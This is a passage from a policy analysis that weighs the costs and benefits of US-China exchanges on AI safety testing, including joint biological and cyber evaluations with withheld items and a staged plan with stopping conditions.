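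The companies drew somewhat different lessons. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and wanted more standardised software, which it thought CAISI and UK AISI could help with. Bowman and colleagues thought direct coordination took a lot of organising and would remain a small part of their testing. They thought openly releasing test materials would be easier to extend to many developers. This is another reason to ask whether publication would serve the same purpose as any proposed joint test.

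### A joint test with withheld items

The company format is risky for rivals because each company sent its test questions to the other's servers, where the other could have kept them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect the tester's secrets particularly poorly. A joint test with China should therefore use models that both sides can download, preferably one Chinese and one American. Each side would run its biological and cyber tests on its own computers and keep the questions and prompts to itself.

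The two sides would exchange scores for each subject, with enough detail to interpret them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), is a good starting point. It asks testers to state a test's purpose, method, model configuration and uncertainty, and to withhold details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil the test.

Both models would already be public, so any safety gain would come from the developers' next releases. Suppose American testers find that the Chinese model helps a novice troubleshoot laboratory work, and Chinese testers find that it does not. The Chinese would then have a specific reason to look again, which is more persuasive than a general rule, so a is 0.3. They would know which subject to examine but not which question exposed the problem, so u stays at 0.1, though it could be higher in biology, where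 Chinese developers have published little.

Most of the leak risk comes from conversation after the test. Testers who are asked why their scores differ will be tempted to explain their elicitation methods. With good rules they will usually resist, so q is 0.15. A useful hint would work immediately on an existing model, so m is 0.2 months, or about six days. The expected loss is 0.03 months, a little under a day, and the test is worth running if a month of lead is worth less than 0.4 H.

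This result depends most on q, because nobody knows how well the testers would keep to the rules. If they answered questions only in writing, and an engineer from an American developer read every answer first, q might be 0.05 and the limit 1.2 H. If they spent a week together in a laboratory, q might be 0.5 and the limit 0.12 H. Written answers would also teach the Chinese side less, which would reduce the benefit.

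The joint test would also give Western governments a rough scale for interpreting later Chinese scores, a benefit the formula leaves out. They would gain this even if no Chinese developer changed anything.

### What the limits mean in practice

| | Testing procedure | Cyber test environment | Joint test, items withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a safer release (a·u·s) | 0.64% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
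| Expected loss of lead (q·m) | 0.005 months | 0.125 months | 0.03 months |
| Pays if a month of lead is worth less than | 1.28 H | 0.096 H | 0.4 H |
| Input that moves the result most | u | m | q |
| Shortest release delay that would repay the leak | About 24 days | About 10 months | 2.5 months |

The last row converts the limits into time, which is possible for cyber risks. If a bad test result leads a developer to delay a model by one month, defenders gain a month to prepare for it. If a leak shortens the lead by a month, defenders lose about a month of preparation. A two-week delay like Z.ai's is therefore worth only half a month of lead, which makes V equal to 2 H. On these inputs, a single delay of that length would not justify any of the three exchanges.

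That changes for the procedure if developers keep using it. Over four releases, a rule would bring roughly four times the gain for the same leak, which would raise the limit to 5.1 H. Two-week delays would then be enough. The limit for the cyber environment would reach only 0.38 H, even if the environment stayed useful for all four releases.

Counting in months works less well outside cyber security. The American lead also has commercial and military value, which raises V. In biology, a test might lead a developer to filter dangerous material out of its next model's training data. If that prevented a catastrophe, H could be worth many months of lead. A joint biological test with tight rules on conversation could therefore be worthwhile when the same test of cyber skills would not be.

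All these figures assume that K, the expected political loss, is zero, but even a small K can change them a lot. The earlier estimate that postponing tighter export controls by six months would shorten the lead by 2.5 months relied on an optimistic forecast of what such controls can do. If an exchange had a 1% chance of causing that postponement, K would be 0.025 V. The procedure's limit would then fall from 1.28 H to 0.21 H, because K would be five times its expected leak. The joint test's limit would fall from 0.4 H to 0.22 H, and the environment's only from 0.096 H to 0.08 H.

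The exchange that leaks least is therefore the most sensitive to politics. An official who proposes an exchange of procedures should put more effort into keeping the talks separate from decisions about chips than into guarding the document. If K exceeded 0.64% of H, exchanging the procedure would not be worthwhile even if nothing leaked.

### Which subject to begin with

Kimmel's 2026 survey offers some evidence on where talks could succeed. Seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks would lead to meaningful progress, and value meant how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took some of the topics from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

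Biological and chemical threats and risks from non-state actors ranked near the top on the combined scores, as did renewed talks on nuclear risk. The former officials and the unofficial participants broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the unofficial participants were more hopeful that it would work on nearly every topic.

The sample was small and hand-picked. In a group of seven, changing one person's score from 2 to 5 moves the average by 0.43 points. The unofficial participants' optimism should also be discounted somewhat, since people who give their time to such dialogues probably believe in them already.

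The survey is still useful for setting a. If the former officials are right and talks make a Chinese developer only 10 percentage points more likely to follow a rule, the procedure's limit falls from 1.28 H to 0.64 H. The survey is of little help in setting u or q, because its questions covered which subjects to discuss, not what to hand over.

The results support starting with biological and chemical misuse by non-state actors. Kimmel recommends a working group on one or two topics that begins with low-cost information sharing. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly want government technical experts to share the best ways to red-team models for biological and chemical risks, in a dialogue that does not aim to negotiate specific outcomes.

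### Stages and stopping points

A government can start with the least risky exchange and use what it learns to judge the next one. The plan below goes no further than reports on unreleased models, and it excludes private cyber environments, elicitation methods and direct access to those models.

| Stage | What changes hands | Go on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written terms | The names of the testing bodies, and lists of permitted and excluded material | Both sides appoint people who run tests | Beijing names no technical body or makes chips a condition |
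| Procedures | Testing and reporting rules, with answers to questions about them | A leading Chinese developer shows that it has used an agreed rule | No Chinese rule arrives within six months |
| Joint test on public tasks | Scores, settings and records of attempts for published models | The scores agree, or the two sides can explain the gap | A large gap stays unexplained, or testers keep asking for elicitation methods |
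| Joint test with withheld items | Scores by subject, with the test settings | A repeat on other published models gives consistent results | Private test material turns up in a Chinese model |
| Reports on unreleased models | Scores, settings and a hash of the weights | Tests after publication confirm the reports | A report proves false by more than chance allows |

The written terms are there because the Shenzhen understanding on military AI left no agreed text to hold either side to. Drawing up lists of what to share is normal even among allies. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the British and American institutes share some kinds of information with other members of their network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case.

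For the joint test on public tasks, the two sides should agree beforehand on what counts as a large gap between their results. If each makes 500 independent attempts and succeeds about a quarter of the time, chance alone will rarely produce a difference of more than about 5.4 percentage points. A larger gap is a reason to compare settings, but it is a reason to stop only if the Chinese testers refuse to show their records or the gap remains after the comparison.

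Waiting for the result of one stage can change the decision on the next. Suppose a month of lead is worth 0.5 H. The joint test with withheld items has a limit of 0.4 H, so it would not be worth running today. Suppose also that officials think there is a 20% chance that a Chinese developer will adopt the agreed procedure. If it does, they would raise a for the joint test from 0.3 to 0.7, and the limit would become 0.93 H. If it doesn't, they would lower a to 0.2, and the limit would become 0.27 H. The government would then run the test only if the developer adopted the procedure, when the test is likely to do some good, and would have given up a few hours of lead to find out.

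An official who does not run the dialogue should judge whether a stopping condition has been met, because those who run it usually want it to continue, especially in the weeks before a summit. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the French testing institute INESIA advises testers to decide in advance which results would change the next step. Negotiators can do the same for each meeting.

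Breaking off talks is also politically damaging, which tempts governments to overlook a breach. Each stage could expire after six months unless both sides renew it, so that neither has to announce that it is ending the talks. Models also change so quickly that a testing arrangement stays current for only about six months. The incident channel should have its own agreement with no end date, because the two governments will need it most when their other cooperation has stopped.
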